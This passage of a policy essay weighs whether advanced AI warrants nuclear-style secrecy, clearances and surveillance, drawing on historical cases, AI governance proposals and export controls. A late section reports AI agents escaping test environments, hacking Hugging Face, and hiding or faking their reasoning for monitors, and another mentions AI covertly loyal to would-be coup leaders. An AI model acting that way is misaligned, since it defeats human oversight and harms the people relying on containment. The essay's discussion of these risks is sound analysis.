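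It is a little easier to set limits on how much of the risk a pause removes. Suppose American grants paid for half of the world's experiments of this kind in 2014. Stopping 11 of 21 projects would have halted about a quarter of the world's total, and the reduction would have been smaller if laboratories in other countries took up the work. Under the expected-harm argument, a reduction of that size could justify the pause if Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures are right, but not if Fouchier's are. Knowing the origin of COVID-19, which remains disputed, would not settle whether the pause was justified either. If the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, it did so while American funding rules were in force, but in a place where the US government could do little to enforce them.

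Controlling materials might remove more of the risk while restricting research less. Companies that make DNA to order can check each customer and compare each order with the sequences of dangerous germs, which would make it harder for an amateur to copy the horsepox experiment. Harvard Medical School reports that NIH-funded scientists have until July 2027 to start buying their DNA only from companies that follow federal screening rules, and until that October to do the same for machines that make DNA. But this too is a funding condition, so a private buyer can still use a supplier that does not screen.

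## Clearances, surveillance and nationality rules for people

American rules also restrict who may handle listed germs. The FBI checks each person first, and a 2001 law bars several groups, including convicted felons and most citizens of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism.

Controls on people set aside different liberal commitments than controls on papers or products do. A clearance system can end someone's career on evidence they never see, which threatens due process. Surveillance sets aside workers' privacy, and nationality rules set aside the equal treatment of foreigners.

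### Clearances and the Oppenheimer hearing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred people from seeing Restricted Data until the FBI had reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty". The Atomic Energy Commission then decided whether giving them access would endanger the common defence and security. Because so much nuclear information was secret, a physicist who lost his clearance could no longer work in much of his field, whoever employed him.

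J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos during the war and was still advising the Commission in 1953. That November, a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. In December the Commission suspended his clearance and sent him 24 charges. Twenty-three concerned his links with Communists, mostly before and during the war, and the last was that he had opposed building the hydrogen bomb.

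One of the charges was serious and true. Early in 1943 a friend had told Oppenheimer of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the conversation and then gave security officers a false account. But the Commission had known about this when it cleared him in 1947.

A board of three men heard the case in private in April and May 1954. Its members had spent the previous week reading the FBI's files with Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, and had refused to let Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, join them. Garrison had at first declined to seek a clearance, and the one he later applied for did not arrive in time, so he had to leave the room during secret testimony. Robb questioned Oppenheimer about his 1943 account using a transcript, made from a secret recording, that Garrison had never seen. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's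 conversations with his lawyers and passing reports to the Commission.

The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed 4–1 on 29 June, citing "fundamental defects" in his character. Henry Smyth, the only scientist on the Commission, dissented. Oppenheimer's consulting contract expired the next day, and the Commission could have ended his access by not renewing it. The hearing therefore protected almost no secrets, but it gave other scientists reason to fear that unwelcome advice about weapons might count against them.

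Jennifer Granholm, the Secretary of Energy, vacated the decision in December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death. Her reasons, given in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (Granholm, 2022), were that the process was flawed and "violated the Commission's own regulations", and that more evidence of bias had since come to light. She did not decide whether he should have kept his clearance.

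Other people got a fairer procedure much sooner. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled for an aircraft engineer who had lost his job after the Navy withdrew his clearance on the word of informants he could not question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees written reasons, a hearing and, in most cases, the right to question witnesses. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left the final judgement about risk to the executive. An employee can now usually contest the evidence, but a judge is unlikely to overrule the decision.

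### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and advised the American military on rockets. In 1949 he applied for citizenship. The following June the Army withdrew his clearance because the FBI believed that he had joined a Communist group in 1938, which he denied. Since he could no longer do much of his work, he decided to go back to China.

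Immigration officers then held him for two weeks and later ordered his deportation as a Communist, but other officials would not let him leave because he knew too much. He spent five years largely confined to Los Angeles County while his knowledge went out of date. The United States let him go in September 1955, during talks with China about American prisoners.

Qian went on to organise China's missile programme, which tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966. Dan Kimball, a Navy official who had urged the government in 1950 to keep Qian in the country, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian doesn't deserve all the credit for Chinese missiles, since the first one was a copy of a Soviet design. He might have gone home anyway, but he had applied for citizenship, so he was probably more likely to stay than to leave. If so, the exclusion increased the danger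 it was supposed to reduce, which means r was negative in the expected-harm inequality.

### Would a plutonium economy need a police state?

In the early 1970s governments expected uranium to run short and planned to fuel reactors with plutonium. Ordinary reactors produce some plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the used fuel. A breeder reactor makes more plutonium than it consumes. A few kilograms are enough for a bomb, and in a plutonium economy many tonnes a year would have moved between factories and power stations. Controlling material usually restricts people less than secrecy does, but controlling this much plutonium would have meant controlling a great many people.

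Russell Ayres worked out what that might involve in "Policing Plutonium", a 1975 law review article:

- The government would have to vet and monitor the industry's workers.
- It would use informers and wiretaps against groups that might try to steal plutonium.
- If some went missing, it would want to search whole neighbourhoods without warrants and detain suspects, and it might resort to torture.

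Ayres expected judges to accept much of this because the fear would be reasonable. He called plutonium the "first rational justification" for widespread spying on civilians. Few defenders of an exception for nuclear technology had put the case so strongly, but Ayres concluded that a free society had a good reason not to adopt a technology that would justify giving up so much liberty.

A British royal commission under the physicist Brian Flowers took up the argument in 1976. The commission was less worried about existing security than about an "insidious growth in surveillance" as plutonium became common. It also feared that after one serious theft the public would demand intolerable measures, by which time the country could no longer do without the fuel. It advised against relying on plutonium unless there was no reasonable alternative. In *The Nuclear State*, published in German in 1977,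 the Austrian journalist Robert Jungk went further and argued that nuclear power itself leads to authoritarian government.

Jungk's readers already knew of one example, Klaus Traube, who managed the West German company that was building a breeder reactor at Kalkar. Through a lawyer, Traube had met Hans-Joachim Klein, who in December 1975 took part in an armed attack on a meeting of oil ministers in Vienna. West German intelligence officers broke into Traube's house around New Year and hid a microphone. They found nothing against him, but the agency had shared its suspicions with his employer, and he lost his job. *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in 1977.

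No statute authorised the bug. The interior minister, Werner Maihofer, defended it under the criminal code's general rule on necessity, which excuses breaking a law to avert a greater danger. Under Gross's model of emergency lawbreaking, officials must admit what they did and let the public judge them, but these officials admitted it only after a magazine exposed the bugging. Traube later became a prominent opponent of nuclear power.

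The forecast came true for people inside the industry. Most countries with plutonium plants vet the staff, and Britain passed a law in 1976 that let its atomic police carry guns. The forecast did not come true for everyone else, mainly because commercial plutonium use stayed small. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, and breeders were expensive and unreliable. President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977, three years after India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a research reactor. The Kalkar breeder was finished but never started.

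France gets about a tenth of its nuclear electricity from recycled plutonium, which travels by road under armed guard, and in 2003 it made details of nuclear transport a defence secret. The French have not had to accept warrantless searches to protect these convoys, which suggests that Ayres overestimated the policing that plutonium requires. This is only a partial test, because nobody has stolen enough plutonium for a bomb, which was what worried the Flowers commission most. Large-scale surveillance of civilians did begin after 2001, but in response to terrorists who had used airliners.

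### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to pursue cases of economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit. It covered many technologies, from seeds to semiconductors. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, warned that Beijing used "non-traditional collectors" such as researchers and graduate students, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021).

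Some of the spying was real. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal jet engine designs. But in most of the academic cases, prosecutors accused scientists of hiding from American agencies that they had Chinese jobs or grants. Wray told Congress in 2021 that the FBI had about 2,000 economic espionage investigations linked to the Chinese government. By that September, the Justice Department's figures showed 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions. The government offered no evidence of economic espionage in any of those four cases, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) noted.

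Several of the cases collapsed:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job after his arrest in February 2020. A jury could not agree on a verdict, a judge acquitted him in September 2021, and the university took him back.
- In July 2021 the government dropped charges against five researchers it had accused of hiding military ties on visa forms. A draft FBI analysis had questioned a main premise of the investigations, according to Voice of America's *US Dismisses Visa Fraud Charges Against Chinese Scientists*.
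- A judge dismissed all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2022. Prosecutors had concluded that they could not sustain them, Thomas (2022) reports.
- A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in April 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeal court threw out the fourth in 2024 because the government had not shown that his failure to disclose a possible conflict of interest mattered (ABC News' *Court voids last conviction of Kansas researcher*).

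How much an accusation harmed a researcher depended partly on the employer. According to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022), MIT paid Chen's legal costs, and more than 170 of its professors signed a letter supporting him. Hu got his job back only after he won his case. The department did win a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, for lying about his paid work for a Chinese university. Lieber took a post in Shenzhen in 2025.

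The effects spread beyond the defendants. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied a parallel campaign by the NIH, which began asking universities in 2018 to investigate undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, about 90% of them over links with China. The researchers compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 against 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the second group's, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

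COVID-19 disrupted work with China, but it probably doesn't fully explain the gap, which began to open in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money. Some of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed said they had become less willing to start projects with anyone in China.

In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin, *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that 72% felt unsafe as researchers and 61% had thought of leaving the United States. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. But publication records also show a steady rise in the number returning to China. One of them, the prominent AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to run a new institute in Beijing, though that offer may have attracted him regardless of what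 the FBI was doing.

Matthew Olsen, the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen 2022), he said genuine security concerns had driven it, but grouping cases under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. He thought this mistrust could damage security by alienating the communities Beijing targets. His division would now supervise academic cases, weigh the evidence of intent and the link to national security, and consider civil remedies instead of prosecution.

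The problem went beyond "perception". The failed cases show that the department charged people on evidence that could not support a conviction, though they don't prove that prosecutors were biased. Congress still nearly revived the programme. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) reports that a House committee voted 34 to 28 in September 2025 to approve language ordering its return, and that lawmakers removed the language only in January 2026.

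Early this year, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (Currier, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China*, quoting an Axios report on the trial).

### Foreign staff at AI companies

The government's June 2026 directive on two of Anthropic's models applied to all foreign nationals and accused none of them of wrongdoing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes its order to cut them off, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", which meant that some people who had helped to build the models could no longer use them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a second letter two weeks later exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for one model, Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the controls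 on both models a few days after that.

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that if the same rule applied to every leading company, developing such models might become illegal, because so many people who work on them are foreign. That is probably an exaggeration, since companies could seek licences or reorganise their teams, but the disruption would be severe. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The figure includes Americans with foreign degrees and immigrants who have become citizens, so a smaller share would lose access. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign staff from the most advanced models altogether, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

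The companies have their own reasons to worry about spies. In October the FBI arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI who had allegedly planted a listening device in a conference room and had been in touch with a Saudi royal (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). He had not been charged with foreign espionage when the Washington Post examined the case (excerpted in Slashdot, *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies*, 2026). Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). This resembles the surveillance of plutonium workers, except that the employer carries it out.

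Just Security proposes a middle course, in which checks become stricter as an employee's access becomes more dangerous. Most foreign staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. Those who work with unreleased models, or test whether a model can help build weapons, would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts abroad. The few who could copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something close to a government clearance investigation.

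This is much fairer than a ban because it is based on what a person has done, but it would still affect Chinese citizens most. Under the deemed export rule, companies can share some controlled technology with citizens of friendly countries without a licence. No comparable exception covers China, and under the arms export rules the government normally refuses Chinese applicants. The NSA's proposal to require clearances for code-breaking research would be harsher still, since the government seldom clears anyone who is not an American citizen.

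Graded vetting also raises Garrison's problem. California, where most of the leading companies are based, gives job applicants the right to see background reports that an employer buys from an outside investigator. Tom Lyons, who works on economic espionage, told the Senate that a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive file and send the company only a recommendation. An engineer could then lose a job over a file that neither she nor the employer had read. Eisenhower's 1960 order would not give her a hearing, because it protects people who need access to classified information, and an AI company's models are not classified.

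## The argument that advanced AI is different

No law makes an AI model secret, so anyone who wants the government to guard models like bomb designs has to explain why ordinary rules on product safety and hacking aren't enough. The explanation usually combines five claims:

1. AI could do enormous harm that nobody could reverse, up to human extinction.
2. It could let many people do cheaply what now takes a government or a team of experts, such as making a biological weapon.
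3. It improves faster than legislatures can pass laws.
4. Its developers may lose control of it, so that it does harm nobody intended.
5. No adequate defence would be ready in time.

Older technologies fit some of these claims. Hydrogen bombs can destroy a country, but very few people can make them. Encryption spreads easily but kills nobody by itself. An engineered virus comes closest, since it can spread beyond its makers' control and before a vaccine is found, but it cannot plan.

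The five claims, if true, establish only that AI is dangerous in an unusual way. Someone who wants secrecy or surveillance must also show that it would remove much of the risk (r in the expected-harm inequality).

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

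In his main example, Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with just glass, metal and a battery. He argues that a ban on nuclear physics would fail, because expelled students would speculate about the reason for the ban until some of them guessed correctly.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a serious crime, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

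He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- Type 1, "easy nukes". Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike". A few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have strong reasons to do so.
- Type 2b, "worse global warming". A great many people each gain by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets". A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who meant no harm set off a disaster. The name refers to an imagined physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter.

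Bostrom's remedy for Type 1 is preventive policing good enough to intercept almost anyone who begins preparing an attack. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags. He calculated that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. A dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so he considered building such a system early and leaving it mostly unused. He admitted that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He also left open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such surveillance would be desirable overall.

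AI could fall under several of these types, which need different remedies. A model that teaches anyone to make a plague is a Type 1 problem. But Bostrom classifies a race to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) as Type 2a in a note. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a more reckless rival. Watching ordinary citizens would not stop that race, and Bostrom thought stronger domestic policing might even worsen conflicts between states. He also had little faith in secrecy, which he called "at best a stopgap measure", because other people can make the same discovery.

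In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is pushing the world towards "easy nukes" and warned against relying too heavily on governance. The hypothesis is also nearly impossible to refute, since even a thousand harmless inventions would not rule out a dangerous one next. It cannot show that AI is the black ball, because that would require evidence about AI itself.

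### Three plans for AI

In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years the US government would be in charge of advanced AI development and the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his). The prediction appears in *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter "IV. The Project".

Elsewhere in the same work, Aschenbrenner wrote that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by Dubach, sets this sentence beside the plan for a national project. This is a very pure case of technological exceptionalism, because Aschenbrenner accepts the ordinary rule and exempts one technology from it. He trusts American checks and balances, which have lasted more than 200 years, to restrain the project.

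The country could afford such a project. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that by the end of 2027 it could reach a scale of training that Epoch had earlier considered for the end of the decade. Its yearly cost would be a smaller share of the economy than the space programme's was in the Apollo years.

Military importance alone does not justify nationalising AI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that every tank depends on electricity and steel, yet the government buys both without nationalising the industries that produce them. The case for nationalising AI therefore has to rest on its danger, but a project that speeds up development leaves less time to learn how to control AI.

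*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposes a state monopoly. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect China to sabotage an American project before it could succeed, by hacking or, as a last resort, by bombing the data centre. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also say that a large share of the project's best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens.

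The plan is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Sellers would need licences that name the chips and the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were still in place, and chips could disable themselves if moved to a country where they were not allowed. Developers would also guard model weights and sensitive research. The plan relies mainly on controlling chips because they are physical objects, unlike algorithms and data. It would also make immigration easier for AI scientists, rather than restrict them by nationality.

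Hendrycks and his co-authors write that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that in an AI race officials would accept a risk above 10%. But Compton could compare his limit with a calculation from known physics. Nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, so applying the same limit would rule out building one without establishing how dangerous it is.

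The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, goes furthest. Four of its staff, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would:

- ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and monitor those above 10^22;
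- put every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings;
- ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, including teaching, funding or publishing it.

Under the proposal, governments would interview people who had worked on the banned subjects, keep track of their jobs, and place auditors inside some companies. A footnote suggests that a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence might be guilty of a crime against humanity. The proposal cites born-secret nuclear data, the deemed export rule and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. These show that governments have imposed such controls, but not that the controls worked.

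Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They propose it anyway, partly because researchers have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, the same ability takes a hundredth as much computation after a little more than four years. Sixteen H100 chips need about two years to train a model with 10^24 operations. If the trend continued, four years later they could train an equally capable model in about a week. A limit on chips would become less effective every year until governments had to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

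The arithmetic is right if the trend holds. But researchers usually test new methods by training models, and the largest tests need thousands of chips. A strict limit on training would probably slow the research as well, even if governments did not restrict publication.

### The case for ordinary rules

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think AI is powerful in the way electricity is. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that drastic measures against superintelligence will "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan expects AI's large effects to take decades and says there is work to do on catastrophic risks "but we're on track".

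They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's defences no matter who has the technology. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, reports that they consider stopping AI from spreading infeasible and probably counterproductive. A later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls trying to stop the spread brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a thief copies a model's weights, every protection that relied on keeping them secret fails at once. A hospital that has repaired its software would still be protected.

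They do not rule out exceptions altogether. They warn that governments that neglect resilience may be "forced to take extraordinary actions" that cost more and achieve less.

*AI is not normal technology* fairly replies that slow early effects do not prove that later ones will be slow. But it also accepts that the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend may be right, because a country facing an abnormal technology cannot risk slowing its own defences. Someone can therefore believe that AI is exceptional and still oppose suspending liberal commitments because of it. Narayanan and Kapoor also give companies no reason to escape ordinary regulation. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

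In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) examines the comparison between advanced AI and nuclear weapons, which she thinks has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies. She finds it helpful in one respect, because the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions of people, just as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. But a missile kills directly, while a released model does harm later, through the people who misuse it. She quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing such a capability to the public. Gibbons still favors action, and wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

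In their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group had defined existential risk using a contested moral view, in which failing to reach humanity's technological potential is a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Bostrom, for example, writes in his paper that a complete end to invention could itself be an existential catastrophe, even though people might go on living much as they do now. Cremer and Kemp wanted a wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking. Their objection is much weaker against Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity dead, which almost any moral view would count as a disaster.

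Secrecy about AI could also help someone seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one person, openly or in secret. It adds that a few executives or officials might demand exclusive use of the most capable models on security grounds, then use them to plan a coup or break into military systems. Clearances and secrecy are meant to create this kind of exclusive access. Forethought therefore advises developers to share their best systems with several independent bodies, and advises governments to avoid a single central project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks".

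Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence, whereas nobody would have one if their treaty worked. That is a reasonable defence of a ban, although the treaty would still give governments strong powers over researchers. The defence does not apply to Aschenbrenner's project, which would give the same government both the technology and the authority to keep it secret.

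### The five claims in late 2026

The claim about losing control has gained the most support this year. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

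More than two dozen sources told Mills about the companies' internal debates. They said the strongest models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or invent a harmless version of it for human monitors. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

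The sources are anonymous, but the companies did not dispute the main point in their published replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Anthropic's warning is a serious objection to keeping the best models inside a few companies or a government laboratory. The public had no access to the models behind the Hugging Face hack. Restricting access can stop outsiders from misusing a model, but it does nothing to stop the model from escaping its developer, and it leaves fewer independent people to notice that something is wrong.

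The evidence for vast and irreversible harm still consists mostly of forecasts. Nothing AI did in 2026 came near Bostrom's threshold. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Researchers know the technology well, but nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions, so it is hard to know how far to trust those estimates. They are still too high to dismiss as Pascal's mugging.

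AI is improving quickly. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. By November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Few legislatures act that quickly, although Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within eight months of the first draft. Rapid progress is also a reason to let an ordinary regulator update its own rules, as drug and aircraft regulators do, and is not by itself a reason for secrecy.

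More than a billion people use AI, which allows a rough check on the claim that it could make it easy to cause mass destruction. Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. If he is right and AI users resemble everyone else, at least a thousand such people already have access to a model. None of them has destroyed a city, so either they cannot yet learn how from public models, or safeguards and the difficulty of getting materials are stopping them. The number of users also weakens the forecast that AI will take decades to spread, though it is much easier for a person to start using a chatbot than for a hospital to reorganise its work around one.

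Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, complicate the case for restriction. Users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot recall them, which makes misuse more worrying. But the best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading closed models, so if an American company keeps a dangerous ability secret, others may still be able to download something similar within a year. In that case, secrecy is useful mainly because it gives people time to fix the weaknesses the ability could exploit.

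The attacks on cryptography show how much those months can matter. AI helped to weaken HAWK before anyone depended on it, but the flaws disclosed in December affect ciphers that some federal agencies may still be using in 2035. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned about this sort of delay. They argued that attackers have an advantage when they target power grids and water systems, which can run outdated software for decades, but less of one when they target a web browser that updates itself constantly. An engineered pandemic would be harder to defend against, because a virus can spread much faster than doctors can develop and distribute a vaccine.

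### Chips, weights and algorithms

Whether AI resembles uranium or encryption depends on which part of AI is being considered, because chips, model weights and algorithms have very different properties. The table compares them with the materials and knowledge that governments have tried to control before.

| | Chokepoint | Ease of copying | Visibility | Civilian value | Defensive use | Time for a rival to catch up |
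|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | None; each kilogram has to be produced | High for large plants, lower for centrifuges | Electricity, research | Deterrence only | Four years for the Soviet Union |
| Encryption | None | Instant and free | Very low | Very high | Its main purpose | None by the 1990s |
| Pathogens | Samples, made-to-order DNA, laboratory skill | They multiply, but making a new one takes skill | Low | Medical research | Vaccines and drugs | About a year for the bird flu hybrids |
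| AI chips | A few companies | Very difficult | High in large data centres, low in small clusters | Very high | Running defensive AI | Probably years |
| Model weights | The developer's computers, until theft or release | As easy as any large file | Very low | Very high | Finding and fixing flaws | Some months |
| AI algorithms | A few thousand specialists | As easy as explaining an idea | Very low | High | Safety research uses many of the same ideas | None once published; otherwise uncertain |

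Chips are the part of advanced AI most like fissile material. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with 10,000 top chips, but finding a cluster of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

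The comparison between plutonium and AI chips has limits. A bomb needs almost as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, whereas the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Plutonium also has few lawful buyers. The chips that train a dangerous model can also serve millions of people who want help with homework or a tax return, so a mistake in controlling chips affects far more people.

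Model weights are more like PGP, because a single leaked copy is enough for them to spread. But PGP ran on a home computer, while a frontier model needs expensive hardware, so a thief without chips can do little with it. A company that guards its own weights is protecting a trade secret and restricts nobody else's liberty, whereas a ban on publishing weights would deny the public models that developers would otherwise release. If only the United States adopted a ban, people could still download Chinese models, which now lead among those with published weights.

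Algorithms are the hardest part of AI to control without controlling people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work, but some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. An inspector can count the chips in a building without learning anything about the private lives of the engineers who use them. But to find out whether an engineer has had a forbidden idea, the government has to question her, read what she writes or ask her colleagues.

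## What governments have done about AI so far

The United States began by restricting exports of chips, the part of advanced AI that an inspector can count. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China. Six weeks later the department published a rule that applied to every seller and also covered the machines that make such chips. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the department tightened the rule to cover those too.

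The policy has since loosened. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing then discouraged its own AI companies from buying the H200 because it wanted them to use Chinese chips.

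The chip controls have been called "a cautionary tale, not a template" because Chinese models drew closer to American ones during three years of tightening. That doesn't prove the controls failed, since nobody knows how far Chinese companies would have got with all the chips they wanted. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip bans troubled his company more than any lack of money. The controls are also fairly mild by the standards of nuclear secrecy, because anyone in the United States can still buy the chips, study them and write about them.

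### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights. Its rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold is a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. By their figures, a training run at the rule's threshold would take 20,000 H100 chips about two months.

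The rule exempted published weights, so a developer needed no licence to put a model online for anyone to download. Oddly, the same developer might have needed one to send the weights to a single customer in Brazil. The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best published one, so the control on each model would have lapsed once a better one was published. Judge Warren made no such allowance for *The Progressive* after the Los Alamos library had put the bomb reports on its shelves.

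Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it considered too bureaucratic, and would not enforce it in the meantime.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The new administration had promised light regulation of AI. Then in April 2026 Anthropic gave a dozen American companies access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Officials drafted an executive order on testing such models. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Trump delayed the order in May because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China. He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

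The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for the following procedure:

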